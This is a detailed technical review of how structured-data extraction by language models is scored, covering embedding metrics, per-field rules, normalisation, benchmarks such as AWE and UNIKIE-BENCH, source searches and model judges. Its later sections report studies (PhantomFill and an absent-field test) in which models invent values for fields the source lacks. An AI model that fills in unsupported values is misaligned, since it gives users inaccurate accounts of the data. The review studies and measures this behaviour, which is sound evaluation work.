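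BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. When Huang and colleagues compared a sentence with its numerically nearest and farthest variants, BERTScore ranked the nearest higher in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based changes, such as shifting a decimal point. When they compared pairs from two different sentences, BERTScore identified the pair with the smaller numerical change in only 67% of cases with random changes and 48% with rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50%. A version of the model with extra training on financial text did no better.

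The comparison across sentences is closer to a scorer's task, since a scorer applies one threshold to many different fields. But some of BERTScore's failures in this comparison may be defensible, because Huang and colleagues rank changes by absolute size. They count going from $1,000 to $1,100 as a bigger change than going from $1 to $50, and a reader could reasonably disagree.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 synthetic financial questions. Each question has two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the model's vector for the question should be closer to the vector for "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to the one for the same sentence with 5%. Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than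 chance for four-digit integers. This task is harder than noticing that two values differ, because the vectors must reflect an inequality. The result therefore shows that embeddings are poor at comparing sizes, but is weaker evidence of whether they would catch a changed value in an extracted field.

Both tests use whole sentences, in which the number is a small part of the text. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) uses phrases about as short as an extracted value, such as "5 meters". It tests 24 embedding models on which of two measurements is closer to a third. On average the models were right 68% of the time, and the best reached 75%. In the two models the paper examines most closely, "2.5 meters" is more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5".

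The same two models also handle faithful variants poorly. One of them, a recent Qwen model, rates "nine liters" as dissimilar to every quantity written in digits, including "9 liters". A scorer built on it could reject "one to seven" for "1 to 7" while accepting a wrong number that looks like the right one.

Cosine similarity gives every part of the vector equal weight, so it might miss numerical information that the vector contains. To check, Opitz and Michail trained a simple regression to find the useful parts. Agreement with the true order on held-out examples rose only from 33 to 36, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

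### Embeddings and negation

Text similarity metrics can miss the effect of "not". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a 2022 test, with only 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs, in which BERTScore and an early embedding model gave high similarity to sentences and their negations. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), He, Zhang and colleagues planted errors in texts and found that BERTScore handled cut-off summaries badly. This failure resembles missing the loss of content in data extraction.

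Newer models have the same weakness. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, each meant to reverse or change their legal effect. Some replace "must" with "may", while others drop a negation or multiply an amount by ten. For each measure, Baral calculated how much of its working range the edit used:

margin = (score for identical sentences − score for the edited sentence) ÷ (score for identical sentences − score for an unrelated sentence)

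A margin of 1 would mean that the measure scores an edited sentence as low as an unrelated one. One version of BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.982 to edited ones and 0.193 to unrelated ones, so its margin was 0.022. The seven embedding and BERTScore measures had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Simple word overlap did slightly better, at 0.079.

The seven measures ranked the identical sentence above the edited one every time, but the difference in scores was too small to act on. A model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, separated the two by a much larger margin of 0.670. Baral cautions that such models see many similar edits in training, so the larger margin may partly reflect familiarity with the form of the edits.

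Errors that resemble misplaced values were especially hard to detect. Swapping "insurer" and "insured" produced an average margin of only 0.035 across all 13 measures, including the inference model.

*LexFlip* has no harmless rewordings for comparison, as Baral acknowledges. A small drop in similarity for a reversed meaning would still be useful if faithful rewordings caused an even smaller drop. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) provides that comparison, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Cao negated the first sentence of each pair and checked whether embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Those partners often differ in some detail, so pairs rated above 0.8 are a better stand-in for faithful rewordings.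 Even there, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases.

In one of Cao's examples, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. Eight of nine models gave the negated sentence a higher similarity score than this paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. With any of the nine, a threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with a sentence about research grants, where a harmless rewording scored 0.96 and a negation scored 0.98.

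BERTScore does no better on longer answers. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models drew conclusions from medical studies, once from the real findings and once from negated versions of them. Average BERTScores against the correct conclusions ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 for the real findings and from 0.840 to 0.845 for the negated ones. In four of the six model configurations, the conclusions from negated findings scored slightly higher.

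Cao reduced the problem without retraining the models by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation, so the vectors evidently contain some of the missing information. But Cao uses these weights only for tasks where negation matters, so an evaluator would have to know in advance which kind of difference to look for in each field.

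## How do field-specific rules separate format from content?

An evaluator who knows what a field holds can choose a comparison that suits it. In a loan agreement, one wrong character in the agreement's identifier is an error, but "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower, and the order of the covenants does not matter. Ferguson and colleagues use examples like these to argue that no single rule can score a whole record. In their benchmark, the schema specifies both what to extract and how to compare each field.

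### One rule per field

The rule sits next to the field's type, under the name "evaluation_config". In simplified form, the entry for the principal of a loan looks like this:

```
"principal": {
  "type": "number",
  "evaluation_config": {
    "metric": "number_tolerance",
    "tolerance": 0.001
  }
}
```

The tolerance of 0.001 lets the output differ from the reference value by 0.1%. The benchmark comes with eight ready-made rules:

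| Kind of field | When the output passes |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and codes | It equals the reference value exactly |
| Categories and status labels | It is equal apart from capital letters |
| Text that may contain typing errors | Its Levenshtein similarity is at least 0.8 |
| Names and free text | A model judge gives its equivalence a score of at least 0.7 |
| Counts | The numbers are equal |
| Amounts | The numbers differ by no more than 0.1% |
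| True-or-false fields | The values are equal |
| Lists of records | A model pairs the records, and the program then scores each pair field by field |

For names and free text, where the decisions are hardest, scoring still depends on a judge model that can be wrong. Someone who knows the subject can give it extra instructions, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as equivalent.

The scoring program reads the schema as a tree. A loan might branch into a borrower, a principal and a list of lenders, and each lender into a name and an amount. The program then goes through the tree, the reference record and the output together. At each field, it checks whether the reference and the output both have a value and, if they do, applies the schema's rule for that field. It then combines the results for the whole record.

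Lists need an extra step to match entries in the output to entries in the key. Ferguson and colleagues give both lists to a language model, which returns the matched pairs and the unmatched entries from each list. An extraction model would then lose no points for listing Ciro Ippolito before Hal Ashby, though it would in SOB.

Zhang and colleagues use a program rather than a model to pair records. It chooses the pairing that leaves the fewest mismatched fields across the whole list. But it ignores order only for lists of records. If a record contains a plain list of values, such as a musician's two occupations, the program marks that field wrong when the model being tested reverses them.

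Even a good pairing doesn't always show what went wrong. Suppose a model swaps the two directors' nationalities, making Ashby Italian and Ippolito American. Pairing the entries by name leaves two wrong nationalities, and pairing them by nationality leaves two wrong names. Both pairings have two mismatches and get the same score, so the program could choose either. If it pairs them by nationality, the list of errors will show two wrong names, even though the model got both names right.

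### Null and missing values

In JSON, a model can show that a value is absent by writing `"maturity_date": null`, which marks the field as empty, or by leaving the field out. Ferguson and colleagues therefore distinguish three states: present, null and missing. They call an error an omission if the answer key has a value and the field is missing from the output, and a hallucination if the answer key has null and the output has a value.

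Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null and give every failure in a single field the same penalty. The two schemes compare as follows:

| Reference | Output | Ferguson and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Field missing | Omission | Wrong |
| A value | Null | No named category | Wrong |
| A value | A different value | No named category | Wrong |
| Null | A value | Hallucination | Wrong |
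| Null | Null | No error | Correct |

The third row is the most serious gap. When a model returns "25 to 35" for "15 to 35 years", the key is not null and the output is not missing, so the error is neither a hallucination nor an omission. Ferguson and colleagues mention "accuracy errors", meaning values that a model extracts incorrectly, but their rules for the three states don't include them. The wrong value fails the field's comparison, as a faithfully reformatted value would if the rule were too strict.

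All seven pairs in SOB's appendix have a value on both sides, so these rules would not label any of the errors among them, including the fabricated "American", the lost figure of 30 minutes and the altered age range. A low hallucination count under this definition shows only that a model usually leaves empty fields empty.

The label can also be too broad, because some values that a model puts in an empty field are misplaced rather than made up. In *Demystifying Funding*, for example, a model gave maximum durations as minimums. A developer would look for a different cause for these errors than for made-up values.

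Ferguson and colleagues publish no counts of omissions or hallucinations. Their appendix gives only the share of valid outputs and the pass rate for each model and document type. Their one breakdown of failures covers invalid outputs, such as empty responses and stray commas. The pass rate can also mix structure with content. Ferguson and colleagues attribute the low rate on sports results to list-level scoring, which penalizes structural differences even when most individual values are right.

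For lists, the scheme used by Zhang and colleagues separates omitted records from invented or duplicated ones. An omitted record lowers recall, the share of expected values that the model found, while an invented or duplicated record lowers precision, the share of returned values that are right. In single fields, an invented value lowers both, just as any other wrong value does.

Field-specific rules also give credit for a correct null, so that a model doesn't lose points for leaving a blank field blank. On a sparse form, this can make a useless output look good. If 70 of 100 fields are blank, an output with no values scores 70%.

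### Normalisation by type

None of the eight rules is specific to dates, units or ranges, so an evaluator using them to compare "December 1st" with "First of December" would have to rely on the model judge. With normalisation, a program instead converts both values to one standard form for their type and checks whether they are equal, which gives the same result every time. The table shows this for four pairs from SOB's appendix and two invented ones.

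| Type | Reference value | Output | Standard forms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 1st | First of December | month 12, day 1; the same | Accepted, correctly |
| Identifier | ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | 9781118902103; the same | Accepted, correctly |
| Range | 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | 15 and 35; 25 and 35 | Rejected, correctly |
| Duration | 90 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5,400 seconds; the same | Accepted, correctly |
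| Range | 1 (extremely true) to 7 (not true at all) | Scale of one to seven | 1 and 7; the same | Accepted, but the output has lost the labels |
| Duration | around 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,800 seconds; the same | Accepted, but the output has lost "around" |

Each conversion uses a fact about the field's type. The program converts a duration to seconds by multiplying it by the number of seconds in its unit. For a range, it reads the lower and upper bounds as separate numbers and takes the unit from the field if the text omits it. The one-digit difference that token F1 and fuzzy matching treated as minor then makes the lower bounds unequal.

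Stripping the prefix and hyphens from an ISBN leaves the comparison of digits just as strict. The digits of a 13-digit ISBN, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, must also add up to a multiple of ten. For the ISBN in the table, the total is 90. Changing any single digit breaks this rule, so a program can detect such an error without an answer key, but it can't determine whether a valid ISBN belongs to the right book.

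Three of SOB's seven pairs have no obvious standard form. One, "a bit more than real time", contains no number to convert. The other two, the project name and the musician's occupation, depend on what the document says. An evaluator can normalise occupations only with a fixed list of allowed terms, and a list that mapped both versions to "country music artist" would hide the fabrication.

If the program turns values it cannot read into null before comparing them, it will accept any two unreadable values as equal. A safer program marks the field as unresolved and leaves it to another rule or a person.

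Zhang and colleagues normalise much less. Their program rewrites eight common date formats as year, month and day. It doesn't change strings that contain only digits, so an account number such as 20190328 doesn't become a date. It does not strip prefixes or convert number words, and it treats the text "1,000" and the number 1000 as different. The ISBN and the December deadline would both fail under these default rules.

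The answer key can list alternative readings of a value, any of which counts as correct. On scanned forms, it can also relax the comparison for particular fields, for example by ignoring capitalization or a final full stop. Zhang and colleagues set these exceptions before scoring and apply them to every system, so nobody can adjust them to favor one model.

### How normalisation goes wrong

A date such as 03/04/2026 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. The numeric formats that Zhang and colleagues list put the month first. Under that rule, a model that faithfully copied 03/04/2026 from a British invoice would fail if the annotator had entered "3 April 2026". If the annotator had copied the date instead, a model that wrongly returned "4 March 2026" would pass. The problem affects every date whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, or 132 days a year. An evaluator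 can avoid it by recording the date order for each document.

Hedges are easy to lose because they are not part of the number. A program that keeps only the number and unit reduces "around 30 minutes", "at least 30 minutes" and "under 30 minutes" to the same 1,800 seconds. Losing "around" makes an estimate look exact, which may not matter much for planning a meeting. Losing "at least" or "under" turns a limit into a measurement. The program can store the hedge separately, as exact, approximate, minimum or maximum, and compare it too. It could then report that an output has the right number but the wrong hedge.

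A numeric tolerance can let a wrong digit count as correct. The rule used by Ferguson and colleagues allows a difference of 0.1%, which is $500,000 on a principal of $500 million, so it would accept $500.4 million. The same rule applied to a year would accept 2018 in place of 2019, because 0.1% of 2019 is about two.

Normalisation already makes "$500 million" and "$500,000,000" equal, so a tolerance is useful only when the key and the output may legitimately be rounded differently. For a figure that the model should copy, exact comparison after normalisation is safer.

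Small exceptions carry similar risks outside the documents they were written for. For scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues provide an option that compares only the last ten digits of phone numbers. That is reasonable on American forms, but it would accept a number with the wrong country code. Another option tries both centuries for a two-digit year. This does little harm for a date of birth, because 2055 is obviously impossible, but a bond could mature in 2055.

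### The AWE benchmark

An evaluator can sort wrong values by how they differ from the answer key, rather than only marking each value pass or fail. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* (AWE) does this for names, dates and numbers in synthetic financial documents with exact answer keys. Mantle sells software that extracts data from financial documents. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Forde (2026), announced the benchmark in September in *Introducing AWE-Bench*.

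AWE has separate comparison rules for names, dates and numbers. It compares names by fuzzy matching and ignores legal suffixes. Dates must match to the day, or only to the month if the document gives no day, so a model gains no points by making one up. Numbers must match within a small tolerance.

The name rule is risky for investment funds because firms often number them. The invented names "Alder Growth Fund II" and "Alder Growth Fund III" differ by one character and have a Levenshtein similarity of 95%, but they would be different investments.

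A value that fails goes into one of several classes. Suppose a table headed "in thousands" lists revenue as 4,250, so that the reference value is $4,250,000:

| Output | Class in AWE | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4,250 | Scale: wrong by a power of ten | The model ignored the heading |
| −4,250,000 | Sign | The model misread a bracket or a dash |
| 4,300,000 | Rounding: within 5% but outside the tolerance | The model rounded the figure |
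| 4,350,000 | Rounding | The model misread a digit |
| 8,250,000 | Wrong | The model misread a digit or took another figure |
| Null | Missing | The model did not find the figure |

A date wrong by up to three days is classed as a "near date". These classes are more useful than a single count of wrong numbers. A sign error turns a profit into a loss. A scale error suggests that the model copied the right digits but missed the unit, and if a whole table is wrong by the same factor, a program may be able to repair it.

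By contrast, *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, from the financial data vendor Daloopa, groups heavy rounding, misplaced decimal points, misplaced thousands separators and wrong signs into one class, "Rounding / Formatting". It reports 18 such errors for models connected to a data source, but readers cannot tell how many were misplaced commas and how many were wrong signs that turned a loss into a profit.

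AWE classifies differences by size, which is weak evidence of their cause. In the table, 4,350,000 counts as rounding, although nobody would round 4,250,000 to it. *The Wealth Operating System* (Forde, 2026) gives the example of an account that should end the quarter at $1,100,000, where an extracted balance of $1,105,000 would leave $5,000 to investigate. The difference is less than 0.5%, so AWE would label it as rounding or, if its tolerance is that loose, accept it.

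Forde also describes an error that an arithmetic check cannot catch. If the model records a $50,000 gain in the value of the account's investments as a contribution from the investor, the balance still adds up, but the record shows money that the investor never paid in. Comparing each field with the key does catch the error, which would probably appear in AWE as two failures, a wrong contribution and a missing gain.

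### What accuracy hides when inventions are left out

AWE's overall accuracy is the number of correct fields divided by the number of scored fields. It doesn't penalize a model for filling in a field that the document doesn't state, or for inventing a list entry, such as an investment that the fund never made. The chart that Forde published at the launch shows accuracy from about 16% to 94% across models, but even the model that scored 94% could have invented any number of these values and entries.

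Suppose a record has ten fields, of which the document states eight and leaves two blank. Model A gets all eight right but invents values for the two blanks. Model B leaves the blanks empty but misses two of the eight stated values. If AWE scores only the stated fields, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stated values | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Invented values | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy as AWE defines it | 100% | 75% |
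| F1 as Zhang and colleagues define it | 80% | 80% |

Model A has a perfect score even though two entries in its record are false. Someone would have to check all ten fields to find them, whereas Model B's gaps are visible. Accuracy of this kind also rewards guessing, because a model that is unsure whether a document states a value can only gain by supplying one. The F1 score removes that advantage but gives two very different records the same score.

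Mantle publishes invented values and list entries in a separate chart. This is better than mixing them into a single score, provided that readers look at both charts. The number of invented values should be divided by the number of blank fields, since a model can invent a value only where the document gives none. If a test set has few blank fields, a single score would make even frequent invention look minor.

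Models can also rank differently on the two measures. When Artificial Analysis (2025) tested models on questions answered from memory, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Extraction is a different task, so these rates do not carry over to documents.

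Mantle has a commercial interest in how models score on AWE. Ten days after the launch, in a post promoting the company's own system, Forde cited the benchmark as evidence that good extraction needs more than current models can do. The system includes a check that removes extra rows introduced when a model sorts extracted amounts into categories, but invented rows like these do not affect the benchmark's headline figure.

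## How can a source search or a model judge check a value?

Checking whether an added word such as "American" is fabricated requires the source document. A program can search the document for the extracted value, or a language model can read the document and judge whether the value is supported. A model judge can also compare the output with the reference value alone, but this works well only for some purposes.

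### Searching the document

The simplest check is a verbatim search, which accepts a value only if the same characters occur in the source. It needs no answer key, so it can be run on documents that nobody has annotated. An approximate search also accepts close matches, which helps when character recognition has misread a letter. A label search requires the value to appear near an expected label, such as "Total due".

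*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), from FlowX.AI, which sells AI software to businesses, describes a system that combines these searches. In its worked example, an extracted amount scores 0.30 if the exact string appears in the document, another 0.40 if it appears beside the right label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size.

The document in the example gives a total due of €1,234.56. The first two rows of the table are theirs. The other two apply the same weights to invented outputs, on the assumption that the document also lists a net amount of €1,028.80 and tax of €205.76.

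| Output for the total due | Class | Exact string | Beside the label | Format and size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,234.56 | Correct value | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1,243.56 | Altered value | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,028.80 | Misplaced value (the net amount) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1234.56 | Faithful variant | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The incorrect net amount scores twice as high as the correct total written without a comma. Removing commas from both the value and the document before searching would fix this case, but other legitimate conversions are harder to undo. If an invoice dated 1 December is payable within 30 days, a model can correctly give the due date as 31 December even though that date appears nowhere on the page. A true-or-false field such as "is_alive" has no string to search for. Very short values are too easy to find. A "7" occurs somewhere in almost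 any long document, so finding one is poor evidence that the model took it from the right place.

Approximate search would find some of the reformatted values, but like fuzzy matching, it can also accept wrong ones. With the insertion-and-deletion formula that RapidFuzz uses, "1,243.56" scores 87.5 against "1,234.56", so a threshold of 80 would accept the swapped digits.

An arithmetic check works better on this invoice. The net amount and the tax add up to 1,234.56, so a program that checks the sum rejects both 1,243.56 and 1,028.80 and accepts 1234.56. But it can't check names, addresses or most dates, because they aren't part of any sum. A failed check also doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong, and the check can fail even when the model copied all three correctly, if the invoice itself contains a mistake.

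In *UNIKIE-BENCH*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a source search on the output of 15 models that read documents as images. They counted a value as faithful if it appeared in the document's text, which they had obtained by character recognition and then corrected. Models with higher faithfulness generally had higher F1, but models with similar faithfulness could differ widely in F1. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to models choosing the wrong candidate, misunderstanding fields or cutting values off in the wrong place. Omissions may also contribute, since leaving a field empty lowers F1 without adding an unsupported value.

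In one of their examples, a model misread a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32, and in another, a model gave an address that appeared nowhere in the document. A search would catch both errors, unless 4.32 happened to occur elsewhere in the document. It would miss two of their other examples, a net total given as the gross amount and an address taken from a neighbouring line.

### The RAGTruth test

Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on RAGTruth, a public collection of responses from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. People had marked any passage in the responses that the source contradicted or did not support. The responses answer questions, summarise texts or turn a structured record into prose.

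The program extracts claims from a response, searches the source for exact and approximate matches, and checks arithmetic. The baseline uses the same claims but accepts only verbatim matches. Răduță and colleagues chose the threshold for flagging a response on 15,090 training examples and applied it unchanged to 2,700 others. They also had two language models judge the same 2,700 responses.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
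|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim search | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.551 | 0.627 |
| Exact and approximate search with arithmetic | 0.415 | 0.842 | 0.556 | 0.640 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | | | | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | | | | 0.843 |

AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen response with an unsupported passage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding approximate matching and arithmetic to verbatim search raised AUROC very little, and the search scored far below the judges with or without them.

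The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every response in this test would have an F1 of about 0.52. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would be 0.349, since 65.1% of the responses were clean.

The search by Răduță and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.776 on prose written from records, against about 0.34 on each of the other two tasks, but flagging every response written from records would have scored about 0.78. The precision and recall they report for each task imply that about 64% of these responses contained an unsupported passage, and the program flagged roughly 840 of the 900. The F1 is therefore weak support for their claim that the search is a strong detector for structured data. The AUROC for this task, 0.667, is better evidence that the search detects something, but it is only a little above the overall AUROC.

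The test also reverses the extraction task, since it starts with a record and asks for prose, and its labels apply to whole responses rather than single values. A search for one amount on one invoice could work much better or worse than these results suggest.

Combining the two kinds of check did not help much either. Averaging each judge's score with the search score slightly lowered AUROC, to 0.841 and 0.837, but slightly raised average precision, another measure of ranking. Răduță and colleagues suggest giving the stronger signal more weight instead of taking a simple average.

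### Asking for a value that is not there

An absent-field test makes fabrication easier to recognise. The evaluator prepares two versions of a page, one with a field's value and one without it, and asks the model to extract the field from both. The only correct output for the second version is null, so a program can count any value as an error without judging whether two strings mean the same thing. The first version serves as a control, because a model that always returned null would get a perfect score on the second version alone.

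Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a small test of this kind from September 2026, with 42 pairs of synthetic web pages and one run per model. The organisation runs a marketplace where AI agents sell services to each other, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need to check results. The 16 models tested filled 20.2% of the absent fields when told not to guess, and 70.7% without that instruction.

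The pages also contained decoys, such as an old price where the current one was missing, or a fact-checker's name where the author's was missing. Firecrawl, a commercial extraction service, filled 24 of 36 absent fields, each time by copying the decoy. These values are misplaced, although Earn an Honest Dollar calls them made up. A verbatim search would have accepted all 24.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) is a more thorough study. It covers 13 models, with 40 or more trials for most results, and includes controls in which the evidence is present. In one set of inputs, a social media post has 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the text of the replies is missing. The model has to describe what people think of the post. In another set, a support ticket includes details such as priority and call length but no transcript of the customer's call.

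Usman kept each input and question the same and changed only the form of the answer. The model answered in prose, in JSON that allowed null or "insufficient_evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. These are the fabrication rates for four of the models on the social media posts:

| Model | Prose | JSON that allows an empty answer | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
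| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

Ten of the 13 models fabricated in every trial with required fields. In that format, a model can answer honestly only by breaking the schema, which Claude Opus 4.8 did in 39 of 53 trials. The last column therefore mainly shows the risk of requiring fields in a schema. The middle column is closer to a well-designed extraction task, and the models differ greatly there. Describing a crowd's mood also takes more inference than copying a price, so the rates may not apply to fields such as dates and amounts.

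In the support-ticket test, the type of field affected whether GPT-5.5 invented a value. When the fields were required, it invented the customer's sentiment in 20 of 20 trials but never invented a quotation. The sentiment field accepted only a fixed set of values, whereas the quotation field accepted free text, and there the model wrote "no quote available". A scorer for absent fields has to recognise such a phrase as an empty answer, or it will count an honest response as a fabrication. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models tested filled every field correctly, so those that refused to fill the form without it were responding to the missing evidence.

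With real documents, an empty field in the answer key doesn't prove that the value is absent from the source. *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs* counts a hallucination wherever the key has "N/A" for a sensor's attribute and the model gives a value. In a few cases, two experts initially disagreed about whether the source paper reported the attribute, then accepted the model's inference and changed the key. Without that review, those inferences would have counted as hallucinations.

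### When the answer key is wrong

Checking the source can also expose mistakes in the answer key. Zhang (*MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, 2026) checked the answer key of a benchmark with 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. Zhang started from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, compared the disputed answers with the documents, and changed 106 entries. In 58 of these, the recorded answer was wrong or incomplete, or the key was wrong about whether the document answered the question. Most of the rest had ambiguous or faulty questions.

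Some of the mistakes in the answer key are the same ones that evaluators look for in models. Amazon's allowance for returns fell from 156 to 62 between 2016 and 2017, a change of −60.3%, but the key had 60.3%. Other answers came from the row next to the right one. Zhang considers these the hardest to spot, because the wrong value is plausible and consistent with the rest of the table.

Zhang's method finds mistakes efficiently, but 106 out of 1,082 is not an error rate for the whole key, because the questions were not a random sample. The method also favours the system whose answers prompted the audit, because checking only the answers marked wrong can raise that system's score but never lower it. Any mistake that the system shares with the key goes undetected.

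*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of all labels are wrong in a benchmark where models sort documents by type. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a leading model, differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 percentage points on this benchmark, while wrong labels alone change measured accuracy by several points. Extracting values is a different task, but for both tasks, a ranking with such small gaps depends on an accurate answer key.

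*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares forms that a language model filled in from radiation-oncology notes with a database that clinical staff had filled in during routine work. In the test set, the model gave a specific value that disagreed with the database in 8.6% of cases. A further check found that the database itself was mismatched in about 7.5% of cases. If the two groups largely overlap, most of the model's apparent errors were errors in the database.

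### A model judge for tables

A source search matches characters, while a model judge can consider meaning. In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) tested whether model judges rate tables extracted from PDFs the way people do.

The usual measures for this task, TEDS and GriTS, compare both structure and text. TEDS treats each table as a tree of rows and cells and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. GriTS aligns the tables as grids and compares their cells. Both compare cell text character by character, so they have the same problem with small changes as the string measures for single values.

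Horn and Keuper illustrate this with a table of test results. In the extracted version, 1.12 became 112 and −2.8 lost its minus sign. Each error removes one character and barely affects the score. Harmless changes in the same table lower the score far more. The extraction program flattened a two-level header, wrote "N/A" for a dash and left formatting code around some numbers.

To compare the measures with human judgment, Horn and Keuper collected 518 pairs of original and extracted tables. Three people rated every pair from 0 to 10, judging whether the extraction preserved all the values and headers and the links between them.

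Each judge model received the original table and the extracted one, but not the PDF page. The prompt allows any output format as long as no information is lost. Above all, a reader who sees only the extracted table must be able to "unambiguously reconstruct every cell-to-header mapping" and all the original content; otherwise, the judge should give a low score. The judge lists up to five of the most significant errors, then gives a score from 0 to 10.

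The table shows how closely each method's scores followed the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship:

| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-31b-it as judge | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small, the weakest of eight judges | 0.76 |
| GriTS | 0.70 |
| TEDS | 0.68 |

On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.89 with the mean of the other two people's ratings, so the best model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The result did not depend much on the prompt. When Horn and Keuper replaced the prompt with a single sentence asking for a score, Gemma's correlation fell only to 0.91.

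The rating screen may have favoured the judges, because it showed people possible differences that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified, to help them find small errors in large tables. Horn and Keuper therefore set Claude's result aside and chose Gemma, which was also much cheaper. They argue that the effect must be small because the next two judges are within 0.02 of Claude. That small gap limits Claude's advantage over other models, but all eight judges would look better if the hints drew people's attention to the kinds of error that models tend to notice. The best judges also agree with each other more closely than the people do, which Horn and Keuper read as a sign of shared habits rather than greater accuracy.

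The correlation of 0.93 also doesn't measure how often judges detect altered values. The 518 tables range from nearly perfect to unusable, so a judge could rank them roughly correctly and still overlook a lost decimal point in an otherwise good table. The study is strong evidence that judges assess overall quality better than TEDS and GriTS do, but weaker evidence that they would catch a particular altered value.

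### A model judge that missed additions

Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), in *IndoNutriQA*, found a more serious gap. Their benchmark has 911 questions about Indonesian clinical nutrition reports, with reference answers written by nutritionists. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for factuality, completeness and clinical safety. Three experts then scored a sample of 50 answers so the researchers could compare the judge's scores with the experts'.

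The judge agreed fairly well with the experts' average on factuality (0.71) and completeness (0.62), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.75, respectively. On safety, the judge's agreement was only 0.13, but the same two experts agreed with each other at only 0.16, so there was no stable human standard to compare the judge against.

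In optional comments on five of the 50 answers, the experts pointed out unsupported additions that the judge had not labelled as hallucinations. In three of these answers, the additions involved figures that could not be checked against the reference answer, which is weak evidence that they were invented. The other two were clearer cases, because each described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record had no weight history. The judge gave these two answers 4 out of 5 for factuality and 5 out of 5 for safety.

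Fatyanosa and colleagues conclude that the judge's hallucination label is not a reliable detector. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the label fails. Comments were optional, so the experts may have noticed more additions than they wrote down.

Part of the explanation is that the judge had only the reference answer and the model's answer, while the experts also had the patient's diagnosis and body measurements. Those two texts don't show whether the record contained earlier weights, so a better judge model would lack that information too.

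The scoring scale may have contributed too. The experts gave the five answers with unsupported additions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for factuality, so a general score can be high despite an invented detail, even when a person assigns it. To count additions, an evaluator needs to ask about them directly.

The experts also flagged three of the 50 reference answers as wrong or contestable, or five if their written comments are counted. One gave shares of protein, fat and carbohydrate that did not add up to 100%. A judge that treats such a reference as correct will penalise a model that gives the right figures.

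### Equivalence and support

The judges in the table study and the nutrition study both compared an output with a reference, but the references differed mainly in how much they covered. The reference in the table study was the entire original table, so a value missing from it was also missing from the source. The reference in the nutrition study was one person's answer to one question, which left out most of the patient's record, so a statement missing from it could be in the record or could be invented.

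Most extraction keys resemble the nutrition answers in this respect. A judge can match "First of December" with "December 1st" from the two strings alone, but it needs the source to assess an added qualifier. Without the source, a judge told to allow extra detail will accept the invented "American", and one told to forbid extra detail will reject "Matte Black" even when the product listing supports it.

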